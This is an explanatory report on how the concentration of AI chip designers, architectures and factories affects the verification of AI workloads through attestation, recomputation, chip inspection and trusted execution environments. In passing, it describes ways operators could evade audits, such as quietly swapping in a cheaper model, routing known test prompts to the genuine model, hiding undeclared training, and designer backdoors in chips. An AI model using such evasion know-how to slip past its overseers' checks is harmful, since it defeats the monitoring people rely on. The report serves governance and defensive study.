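# Concentration and diversity of AI chips: effects on verification and secure computing

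## What are AI chips asked to prove, and why does the choice of chip matter?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of machine learning fast. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, and most come from a few designers. Nvidia, well ahead of the rest, sells off-the-shelf accelerators, which any buyer can order. Google, Amazon and some others design in-house accelerators, built first for their own data centres, though they later rent out or sell some.

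People outside a data centre often want evidence of what its chips are doing. A customer may want to know that a cloud company is running the model they pay for, and a government may want to know that a rival state is keeping to a treaty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about how AI systems were developed, how they behave and how safe they are. It lists checking computing workloads, the jobs that chips run, as an open problem. The difficulty depends partly on which chips the data centre uses and how similar they are.

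### CPUs, GPUs and in-house chips

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor found in every laptop and server. Much of its circuitry is there to handle unpredictable programs, by guessing which instruction will come next and reordering work to avoid sitting idle. Neural networks need little of this, because answering a single prompt takes billions of multiplications and additions in a predictable order, and many of them can happen at the same time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, suits this task much better because it has thousands of small cores working in parallel. ByteByteGo's *How Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* explains that early GPUs still carried some overhead from their origins in graphics. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose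 chips costs tens to thousands of times as much as running it on leading AI chips.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the best-known in-house chip. Its core is a grid of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes data to its neighbour. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* gives the grid as 128 by 128 circuits in the generations before v6e and 256 by 256 in v6e and its successor, TPU7x. "TPU" is therefore the name of a family of chips that differ in architecture, meaning the arithmetic units, memory, number formats and instructions that software uses. Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes the sixth generation as custom-designed and offers it to cloud customers, so "in-house" refers to a chip's origin, and outside customers may use it too.

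### Who sells a chip, which architecture it has, and who makes it

Discussions of concentration often conflate these three facts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that is concentrated at several points: Nvidia in chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and a few others in the equipment that chip factories use. But a market can be concentrated at one point and diverse at another. A data centre that buys from two designers has at least two architectures, but it still depends on one manufacturer if both designers use TSMC. A data centre that buys from one designer for several years may also end up with several architectures. And a customer who rents chips from a cloud company deals with a seller that may have neither designed nor made them.

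The distinction matters because different kinds of evidence depend on a chip's architecture, its designer and its factory. Architecture affects whether one machine can reproduce another's results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designer usually decides which firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it) the chip will accept. Trusting anything the chip signs therefore mainly means trusting the designer. The factory could in principle add circuitry that the designer never drew. According to Baker and colleagues, hardware security research often treats the manufacturer as the suspect, and the problem is worse when the designer is suspect, because a chip can then match its published design exactly and still contain a backdoor.

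### A data centre that serves only one approved model

Suppose a developer tells an outside auditor that a data centre only serves one approved model. For this to be true, the answers users receive must come from that model, and the chips must not be doing anything else, such as training a new model or serving a version without safeguards. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish checking *declared* uses of computing power, which the operator reports, from ruling out *undeclared* ones. They think a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weaker one.

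The auditor might begin by asking the model questions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They made cheaper copies of four open models by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, then trained classifiers on 10,000 text samples from each version to tell original from copy. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one family, so the method catches crude substitutions but misses subtle ones. A provider can also recognise a well-known test question and send it to the genuine model, while using the cheaper copy for all other questions. Better methods exist, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that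 many of them assume access that outsiders do not have, either to a model's internal values or to trusted instruments inside the service.

Audits do not yet confirm even the first half of the developer's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at level 1, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in deployment. Level 2 audits cannot reveal undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems, so they do not test the word "only" in the claim. Testing it requires level 3 or 4, which the paper describes as not yet feasible.

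### Attestation, recomputation and inspection

Three kinds of check rely on the chip itself. One is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the firmware and software it has loaded and a remote party checks the signature. The small component that holds the secret key is called the chip's root of trust. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, a certificate that ties a given output to a given model and input. This would be close to ideal for an auditor, who could confirm which model produced the output without seeing the model itself. To show that a chip did only what its operator says it did, the certificates would have to cover everything the chip did, and the operator must have no way to discard any of them. The auditor also has to trust whoever designed the chip and controls its keys. Baker and colleagues doubted in 2025 that the security features in current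 and next-generation AI chips would be robust enough for this.

Recomputation means running a declared job, or a sample of it, again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the operator reports enough detail for a data centre trusted by both sides to repeat the work. Ideally, that data centre discloses only whether the result matched. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that repeats only part of the model's calculation. The provider records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with cryptographic fingerprints of them. The client then picks a block and repeats its calculation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that shields code and data from the machine's operator. A substituted model should produce values that do not fit the record. Both methods require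 protected access to the developer's code and model, which are among its most sensitive property. The choice of chip also matters because results depend on the specific hardware product, which Baker and colleagues warn may make an honest operator's results hard to replicate.

The remaining check is to take a sampled chip apart. Engineers remove its layers one by one, scan each with a microscope and compare the layout with the one the maker disclosed. A chip's hardware auditability is the extent to which an outsider can establish in this way that it matches its maker's account. This inspection supports attestation, because a signature is worth little if the circuit behind it differs from the published design. It cannot show which model the chip was running last week. On-site inspection of facilities is a separate check, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as deployable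 today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues (2026), by contrast, place destructive testing of chips in the highest of their four levels.

Recomputation can confirm that the approved model did the work the developer declared, but it cannot show that the chips did no other work. For that the auditor needs a sum. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the idea: verify every workload the operator declares, add up the operations, and see whether they account for the data centre's whole capacity. In one version from Baker and colleagues, the calculation is

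chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieves on useful work. Take invented figures. A thousand chips run for 100 hours, each with a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the auditor has confirmed 1.08 × 10²³ operations of approved work. At 40% utilisation that work fills 75,000 of the 100,000 chip-hours, and the auditor should ask about the other 25,000. At 30% it fills all of them and there is nothing to ask about. Real utilisation runs from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programming. Baker and colleagues advise assuming a high figure, which leaves the operator less room to hide. Both the peak speed and the achievable utilisation are properties of a particular chip, so every additional design in the building gives the auditor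 another pair of numbers to establish. If the auditor distrusts the designer, the published peak speed needs checking too.

Other evidence comes from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to fingerprint and timestamp all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that the operator must later show that its declared jobs match the record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) fits a model to recordings of the current that a GPU draws during declared work, then treats departures from that pattern as a warning sign. This method needs no examples of cheating, but an operator can corrupt it by secretly training an AI model during the reference recording. Both methods could help show that a data centre ran only its declared jobs, while relying less on the chip's own security features.

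### The 2020 argument about commodity hardware

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) probably contains the first clear statement of how the choice of chip affects such checks. The paper argues that AI developers should move from ethical principles to verifiable claims, which are statements specific enough to be false and for which outsiders can weigh evidence. One of its examples is a cloud customer who wants assurance that an AI service is not running a less powerful model than advertised, which is half of the claim about the data centre.

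They made two points in favour of standard hardware. The first was that if AI systems run on standardised, publicly available machines, or "commodity hardware", other people can obtain the same machines and try to reproduce a technical result, which helps auditors as well as scientists. They also argued for giving academics more computing power to reproduce results.

Brundage and colleagues' other point was that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, were in 2020 "only available on commodity (non-specialized) hardware". Researchers had demonstrated machine learning in enclaves on CPUs and GPUs, with some loss of performance. In one case, training a small image-recognition network inside a CPU enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. Brundage and colleagues knew of no such demonstration on chips directly optimised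 for machine learning, such as TPUs, and they gave an economic reason to expect delay. An enclave ties high-level security guarantees to the low-level layout of a chip, so each new design needs new investment, which the designer recovers across all the chips that share the design. If the security work costs *F* and the designer makes *N* chips, the cost per chip is *F*/*N*. A $50 million effort (an invented figure) adds $50 to each of a million chips and $5,000 to each of ten thousand. Security therefore costs more per chip when designs are replaced quickly or made in small numbers. Many makers of specialised chips were also small compared with Intel or Nvidia, and some layouts might need entirely new kinds of protection. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended that industry and universities work together to develop security features for AI accelerators.

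This argument is now dated. In 2020, "commodity" hardware was usually both available to anyone and general-purpose, and Brundage and colleagues counted GPUs as commodity hardware and TPUs as specialised. Today's leading off-the-shelf accelerators are specialised AI chips on general sale. O'Gara and colleagues treat Nvidia's data-centre chips as a separate product from its gaming GPUs, and they cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The claim about enclaves is also dated. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google as designers that had implemented or announced some form of confidential computing, the practice of running workloads inside TEEs. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues mentioned a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used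 enclaves on Nvidia's H100, although only with small systems outside production.

The 2020 text's reasoning about fixed costs still holds, but it depends on how many chips share a design. An in-house chip made in very large numbers can spread the cost of security work as well as an off-the-shelf chip can, so the text's distinction between "commodity" and "specialised" chips does not match the distinction between Nvidia's chips and Google's. A market with one dominant designer still bears the cost if that designer brings out a new architecture every year or two.

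### Two hypotheses about fewer designs

One hypothesis is that fewer chip designs make verification cheaper. If all the chips share one architecture, an auditor can buy a small cluster of the same product to rerun computations, learn one format of signed report, and pay only once to take a chip apart. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts as a challenge for hardware-based verification, because a mechanism has to work on all of them.

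The opposing hypothesis is that fewer chip designs mean trusting fewer parties. If one company designs every chip, every piece of evidence depends on that company's keys and engineers and is exposed to its mistakes. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if there is more than one supplier, a verifier could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, because uncoordinated backdoors would then show up as disagreements between the results.

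Both hypotheses can be true at once, which gives the auditor a trade-off in the data centre with one approved model. If the auditor repeats a sample of the work on the same product that the developer uses, honest results should match closely, so a mismatch is informative. But if the designer has left a flaw or a backdoor in that product, the auditor's machine has it too, and both machines may produce the same wrong answer. A machine of another design would be much less likely to share the fault, but it would also introduce small numerical differences, and the auditor would have to decide which differences are innocent.

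## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips, and is the range of designs shrinking?

Nvidia remains far ahead of other AI chip designers, and Google is second and growing. The number of designs on sale has held steady, but one Nvidia architecture, Blackwell, now makes up about half of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, because Nvidia, Google and most of their rivals depend on TSMC.

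### Nvidia's share and Google's

Most public figures on this market are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research organisation estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, and most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that the organisation first estimated Amazon's sales of its Trainium2 chip through 2025 at 2.5 million, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a number.

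About 21 million H100-equivalents have been sold since 2022, of which Nvidia designed about 65% and Google about 18%. These figures combine Epoch AI's January 2026 table of shipments by chip and quarter, which is complete up to September 2025, with totals for the last quarter of 2025 from Voronoi, a data graphics site. The table still contains the old, higher estimate for Amazon, and correcting it would raise Nvidia's share by almost two percentage points.

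Much of the fall in Nvidia's share from 100% in early 2022 is an artefact of when the table begins to include other companies. It has no entries for Google before the last quarter of 2022, and Epoch AI describes its tracking of TPUs as starting in 2023, but Google had TPUs before then, including the TPU v4i from 2020. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only in 2024. Their addition lowers Nvidia's share of quarterly shipments from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next quarter, although Nvidia shipped more capacity in the later quarter.

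A fairer comparison uses only Nvidia and Google, the two companies with a longer record. Nvidia's share of the capacity these two shipped fell from 87% in the third quarter of 2023 to 81% at the end of 2024 and 75% at the end of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's estimates for April to June 2026 as 62.5% for Nvidia, 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for Huawei, which puts Nvidia at 71% of the two-company total. Nvidia's lead is therefore shrinking, though much more slowly than it appears to in the raw chart, and Google has gained most of the share Nvidia lost.

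The balance may have shifted further in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 800,000 chips.

### A concentration index

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

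H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 for a single supplier and near zero for many tiny ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, which is easier to picture. The results below use Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Shipments (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
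| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515 | 100 | 4,823 |

The index is about 4,820, equivalent to a market with 2.1 suppliers of equal share. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Of the five inputs, Huawei's 132,000 matches Epoch AI's January table, and Amazon's 221,000 is close to the quarterly figure implied by Epoch AI's revised Trainium2 count. The Nvidia and Google figures are harder to confirm because the January table covers only the first weeks of their quarter. The result does not depend much on them, however. If Nvidia's true figure were lower by a factor of 1.5, the market would have the equivalent of 2.5 equal suppliers, and if Google's were lower by the same factor, it would have 1.9.

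The shares for the second quarter of 2026 give an index of about 4,600, equivalent to 2.2 equal suppliers. Even if Google's shipments doubled after June, as Broadcom's did, and every other company's stayed flat, which is unlikely, the index would fall only to about 4,170, or 2.4 equal suppliers. As Google catches up, the market moves from one dominant designer to two large ones, and two equal designers alone would still give an index of 5,000. For supply to be spread more widely, AMD, Amazon or some newer company would have to grow.

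Measured concentration depends more on the unit used than on the quarter chosen. By number of chips, Nvidia shipped only about 42% of the total in the third quarter of 2025 and Google about 32%, according to the January table corrected for Amazon. That makes supply as concentrated as it would be with 3.3 equal suppliers. Nvidia's share of peak speed is larger because its chips are faster on average, and its share of revenue is larger still because they are far more expensive. Hindustan Times compares Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion in its latest quarter with $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chips and $8.5 billion for AMD's data-centre business.

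The right measure of concentration depends on the kind of check. For an inspector who takes sampled chips apart, the number of physical devices matters, and by that count the supply is more diverse than headlines suggest. Nvidia's designs have a larger share when chips are measured by peak speed, which is what matters to an auditor who adds up declared operations.

The index also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because Epoch AI does not count them. Epoch AI believes that both companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon do. Including these chips would lower the index slightly.

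### The range of architectures

Epoch AI's table first covers all five designers in the first quarter of 2024, when it lists eleven products. It lists thirteen in the third quarter of 2025, so by this simple count the range of chips grew a little.

Some of the thirteen products are closely related. Nvidia's H20 is a weakened version of the Hopper architecture made for China. The B300 is a mid-generation update of the B200, with a different processor die and more memory, and both belong to the Blackwell architecture. An auditor would probably treat the thirteen products as about eight architectures, several of them with very small sales.

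Capacity has become more concentrated in one architecture. Summing the January table shows that Blackwell made up roughly 35% of all capacity sold by September 2025. By mid-2026 its share had reached 50%, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on Epoch AI's estimates. The article also reports results from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long text already in memory. Such work depends heavily on the size and speed of a chip's memory and on its links to other chips. On this measure Blackwell had about 73% of the world's capacity and the TPU v7 about 14%, a concentration equivalent to having at most 1.8 suppliers of equal size. These figures are modelled and ignore software quality. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, a Blackwell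 system delivered about half of the estimated throughput.

So Nvidia has been losing share while its newest architecture has been gaining it. This can happen because sales grow so fast that a successful new chip soon outweighs everything sold before it. Blackwell's share will shrink in turn as newer chips replace it. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* reports that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, was already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in August 2026.

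Of the Nvidia capacity sold between 2022 and September 2025, about 54% was Blackwell, 43% was Hopper and 3% was the older Ampere, so an auditor rerunning work from an all-Nvidia data centre of that age might need machines with two or three architectures. Google replaces its chips more abruptly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes TPU production as switching from one generation to the next with little overlap, apart from a separate line of training chips. Google bought about 2.4 million TPU v5e inference chips over roughly two years, then moved to the v6e. It buys one or two designs at a time, but a data centre that keeps its older chips in service will have more.

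Chips from different companies can also have similar designs, which measures of concentration by company don't capture. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all sell accelerators that surround large multiplication units with fast memory, and all now link them into racks or larger groups. AMD's Helios system joins 72 GPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 servers up to 144 chips and Google's Ironwood pods 9,216. AMD's HIPIFY tool helps translate code written for Nvidia's GPUs, which would be much harder if the two companies' chips worked on different principles. For programmers, AMD's and Nvidia's chips are probably more similar to each other than either company's are to Google's.

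GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report* cites the market researcher Jon Peddie Research, which sees more variety than this and says the industry "no longer revolves around a single architecture". That fairly describes what companies offer and where investors put their money, but it is hard to reconcile with Blackwell's share if it refers to what data centres have installed.

### Shared factories, memory and design partners

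Far fewer independent companies manufacture AI chips than design them. Hindustan Times notes that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. Suppose TSMC made every chip in Epoch AI's count for the second quarter of 2026 except Huawei's. Its share would be about 97%, and the concentration index for manufacturers would be above 9,300, equivalent to 1.07 suppliers of equal size. This is an upper bound on concentration because TSMC makes most, not all, of Nvidia's processors, but manufacturing would still be highly concentrated if TSMC's share were a few percentage points lower.

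TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory in one unit. Epoch AI's cost model for the TPU includes TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, and analysts estimate Amazon's output of Trainium chips from the share of CoWoS capacity TSMC has allotted to them. Rival chip designers therefore compete for the same packaging capacity. The memory comes from a small group of companies. SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips need, and Samsung agreed in March 2026 to work with AMD on its next generation.

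Design work overlaps as well. Google designs the high-level architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design, which fixes where each circuit lies on the silicon, and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom does similar work for other companies. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in the summer of 2026 Broadcom began shipping a new Google chip, the TPU 8i, and OpenAI's first chip. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* also lists a custom chip for Meta. Google, OpenAI and Meta therefore share a partner that knows the layouts of all three chips and might make the same mistake in each. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes a long-term agreement that extends Broadcom's role to future generations of TPU.

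The overlap is partial. Google also works with MediaTek of Taiwan. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and uses the outside firms Marvell and Alchip for part of the work. Huawei's manufacturing difficulties have more to do with export controls than with a shared partner.

A buyer who wanted protection against a fault or sabotage at TSMC would need chips from another manufacturer, but other manufacturers made almost none of the capacity in Epoch AI's count.

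### Why buyers end up with the same chips

The cost of designing a chip, like that of securing one, is mostly fixed. A large buyer deciding whether to replace Nvidia's chips with its own can work out a break-even number:

break-even number of chips = design cost ÷ saving per chip

Epoch AI's price estimates give a rough idea of how many chips a company must buy before designing its own saves money. Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, which costs about $5,000 to make. An Nvidia B200 sells for about $37,000 and costs about $6,400 to make. A TPU v7 has about 92% of a B200's rated peak speed, so the same capacity from Nvidia would cost about $34,000, which is about $22,000 more. If the design cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the buyer would break even at about 45,000 chips. At $5 billion, it would take about 227,000.

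The saving shrinks quickly if the new chip performs worse in practice. Suppose immature software limits the TPU to 60% of the useful work that its peak speed implies, relative to the Nvidia chip. It then replaces about $20,400 worth of Nvidia hardware instead of $34,000. The saving drops to $8,400, and the break-even number rises to about 120,000. At around 35%, the saving disappears and no volume is large enough to break even. The calculation also leaves out networking, electricity and the salaries of the people who rewrite the software, which could move the result in either direction.

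Few companies buy enough AI chips to justify designing their own. Google took about 730,000 TPU v6e chips in the third quarter of 2025, so it would pass any of these thresholds within months. A university or small company that needs 5,000 chips would save $110 million at most, far too little to pay for a $1 billion design. Five large buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, all of them except Oracle now have their own accelerators, while Oracle has chosen to build large clusters from Nvidia and AMD chips.

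The designer of a new chip also has limited time to sell enough of them before the next generation makes it obsolete, and the market leader can shorten that time by spending heavily. According to Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*, Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in its 2026 financial year, up from $7.3 billion three years earlier. That figure covers all of Nvidia's products, so it is a poor guide to the cost of developing one chip, but few rivals could match it.

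Software is the second reason. Most AI programs reach Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform, and many contain code hand-tuned for it. AMD has an open alternative, ROCm, but AMD itself says the tools of the two platforms "are not directly interchangeable". A buyer who switches chips has to translate its CUDA code, test it and recover the lost speed. Anna Wu, an investment strategist cited by Hindustan Times, calls moving away from Nvidia slow and costly.

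In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks are her main example. Their central ideas were decades old, but they did poorly on ordinary processors and succeeded only when researchers ran them on GPUs, which companies had built for video games. Such success reinforces itself, because researchers prefer ideas that run well on the chips they have, and chip designers optimise for the ideas that researchers already use.

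If Hooker is right, Nvidia's market power is only one of the pressures making chips similar. Google and Amazon design for the same kind of neural network as Nvidia does, so their chips would have much in common even without CUDA. Her argument rests on historical cases and is hard to test, because nobody can count the good ideas that failed for lack of a suitable chip. Still, it fits the last few years, in which new entrants have mostly offered cheaper ways to do the same arithmetic.

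Supply contracts also tie buyers to their current suppliers. Amazon's cloud division designs its own chip, Trainium, yet ITPro reports that it plans to buy another two million Nvidia GPUs, less than six months after announcing plans for one million. Its customers want to rent Nvidia chips, and it needs more capacity than any one source can deliver. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told reporters that data centres can buy from other companies only as long as those companies have chips to supply. A chip designer that didn't reserve factory space a year or two ago has little to sell today, even if its design is good.

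### Outside sales and the new alternatives

Until recently, customers could rent TPUs from Google but could not buy them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in 2025 that Google would sell whole TPU systems to other companies, and that demand from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was at least a million chips. According to ServerNews, Google now rents TPUs through its cloud, sells them for installation in customers' own data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

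Morgan Stanley estimates, according to ServerNews, that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 for $84 billion and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028 for $108 billion. Analysts' forecasts deserve caution, but even $84 billion for all of 2027 would be less than Nvidia earned from data centres in the three months to July 2026. Google now benefits from long contracts too. Anthropic has committed to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and Broadcom has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal to finance TPUs for Anthropic.

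Outside auditors once could not buy a TPU to rerun a Google computation. This will become easier if Google sells TPUs more widely, but so far the buyers are very large companies, and nobody can order a single TPU the way they can order a GPU.

The software barrier is falling as well. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that for years ran best on Nvidia's chips. Google's TorchTPU project aims to run PyTorch natively on TPUs, and TorchNeuron is Amazon's counterpart for Trainium. Amazon says that PyTorch programs run on Trainium "without modification", but they may not run fast, because hand-tuned CUDA code still needs a replacement.

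Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and chooses among them according to the task. One developer can evidently keep a leading model working on several architectures. But Anthropic is among the largest buyers of AI chips and can afford specialist engineers for each architecture, so its experience applies more to the biggest laboratories than to other developers.

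The contracts that AI laboratories have announced suggest that chip supply will become more varied than current shipments are. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports a tally of these deals by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, covering capacity due in 2026 or later. Nvidia has 28% of the announced gigawatts, custom chips made with Broadcom 23%, AMD 18%, Trainium 16%, TPUs 14% and the start-up Cerebras 2%. The Herfindahl index for these deals is about 2,060, which is equivalent to 4.9 equal suppliers, more than twice the number for shipments. But Broadcom also makes most TPUs, and counting these and its custom chips as one supplier lowers the number to 3.7.

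Exame stresses that these are announced deals, which may arrive late or not at all, and that they do not measure market share. They also cover only the AI laboratories, which have more freedom to use unusual chips than an ordinary business does. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, for instance, provides for 6 gigawatts over several generations of GPU, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. The tally is best read as a sign of the supply the largest buyers would like to have. They have good commercial reasons to want several suppliers and have begun to sign contracts with them.

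Start-ups with unusual designs have had a harder time. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which other companies cut into dozens of chips. Its 0.75 gigawatts in Cembalest's tally show that it still had significant orders under its own name in November 2026. Groq built its chips around fast on-chip memory to speed up answers from AI models. In December 2025 it announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would move there, while Groq would continue as a company. Nvidia now has a role in one of the few designs that differed most from its own, though the technology may well reach more data centres this way than Groq could have reached alone.

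## Which chips can prove what they are running?

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can give an outsider signed evidence of the software they have loaded, known as attestation, and few other AI accelerators can. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators, found complete attestation from only three vendors: Nvidia, Huawei and the British company Graphcore. Google plans to offer a TPU system with confidential computing in 2027. Attestation helps an auditor, but it mostly describes the machine at startup, so it is limited evidence of what a chip is running later.

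### The steps of a remote attestation

The auditor of the data centre with one approved model could start with a single server. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how CPUs attest to their software. Accelerators that support attestation follow much the same procedure.

1. In the factory, the maker fuses a unique secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to certify a second one, the attestation key, which will sign its reports.
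2. Each time the chip starts, permanent code in its read-only memory runs first. This code computes a hash of the next piece of software, records it and starts that software, which does the same for the piece after it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Engineers call the process measured boot.
3. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
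4. The chip signs a report containing the recorded measurements, its firmware versions and the nonce. The operator can't submit last month's report again, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
5. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the vendor's root certificate. The auditor also checks that the certificates are still valid, that the measurements match the approved software and that the firmware has no known flaws.
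6. If everything matches, the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the model's weights, and users can open encrypted connections to the TEE.

In step 2 the chip doesn't need to store a long list of hashes. It can keep a single value and update it:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of software)

Each record depends on everything recorded before it, so malicious software that loads partway through startup can add new records but can't remove its own fingerprint or restore the value the auditor expects. Measured boot records bad software but doesn't stop it from running. A related technique, secure boot, blocks software that lacks a valid signature.

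The last two steps must come in that order. Gloria Z warns that if a server accepts weights or prompts before anyone has checked its report, it will hold sensitive data while its state is still unconfirmed.

The vendor has several jobs in this procedure. Nvidia, for example, makes the GPU, certifies its key and runs an online service that checks the reports. An auditor who used a different checking service would still need Nvidia's certificates. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could forge reports without having a chip.

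### Extending a TEE to accelerators

A CPU's TEE protects the memory that the CPU controls. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written programs. AMD and Intel now offer confidential virtual machines, which behave like ordinary virtual machines except that the CPU encrypts their memory so the operator's software can't read it. An accelerator has its own cores and memory, which the CPU's memory controller doesn't manage.

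The CPU therefore has to pass prompts and model weights to a separate accelerator, usually over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a CPU and add-on hardware. A dishonest operator might read or alter the data on the way, load modified firmware onto the accelerator, or replace the accelerator with software that imitates one. To rule out these attacks, the accelerator needs its own root of trust and its own signed report. Once a program in the confidential virtual machine has checked that report, the two devices agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them. On Nvidia's H100, the data goes through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory outside the protected region where one device writes encrypted data for the other to read.

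An auditor would rather receive one report than several. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, combines them. A small program runs first inside the confidential virtual machine, fetches the attached GPUs' reports, and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs. Wang and colleagues see a drawback in sending the accelerator's evidence through the CPU maker's attestation service. Everyone involved then has to trust the CPU maker fully, and the CPU maker may learn the accelerators' identities and security settings through this service. They recommend keeping the two attestations separate or adding cryptographic methods that hide such details.

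A data centre with three brands of accelerator may therefore depend on a single CPU maker for part of every attestation, which counting accelerator designers alone would miss. AMD claims that more than ten leading cloud companies and AI laboratories have chosen its EPYC processors as host CPUs, which manage accelerators, for systems that use AMD GPUs, Nvidia GPUs and custom chips. This is a marketing claim, and it doesn't mean that all of those companies use the processors' security features.

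Large models are harder still to verify because they don't fit on one chip. Each accelerator is a separate TEE with its own report, and the auditor also needs to know that the encrypted connections join those accelerators and no others. An unattested chip could send false results to the rest, and an unprotected cable could reveal the model's intermediate values, so the system has to protect every connection. Eight chips form 28 pairs that might exchange data, and 72 chips form 2,556, although real networks don't connect every pair directly.

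### What a valid report leaves unproven

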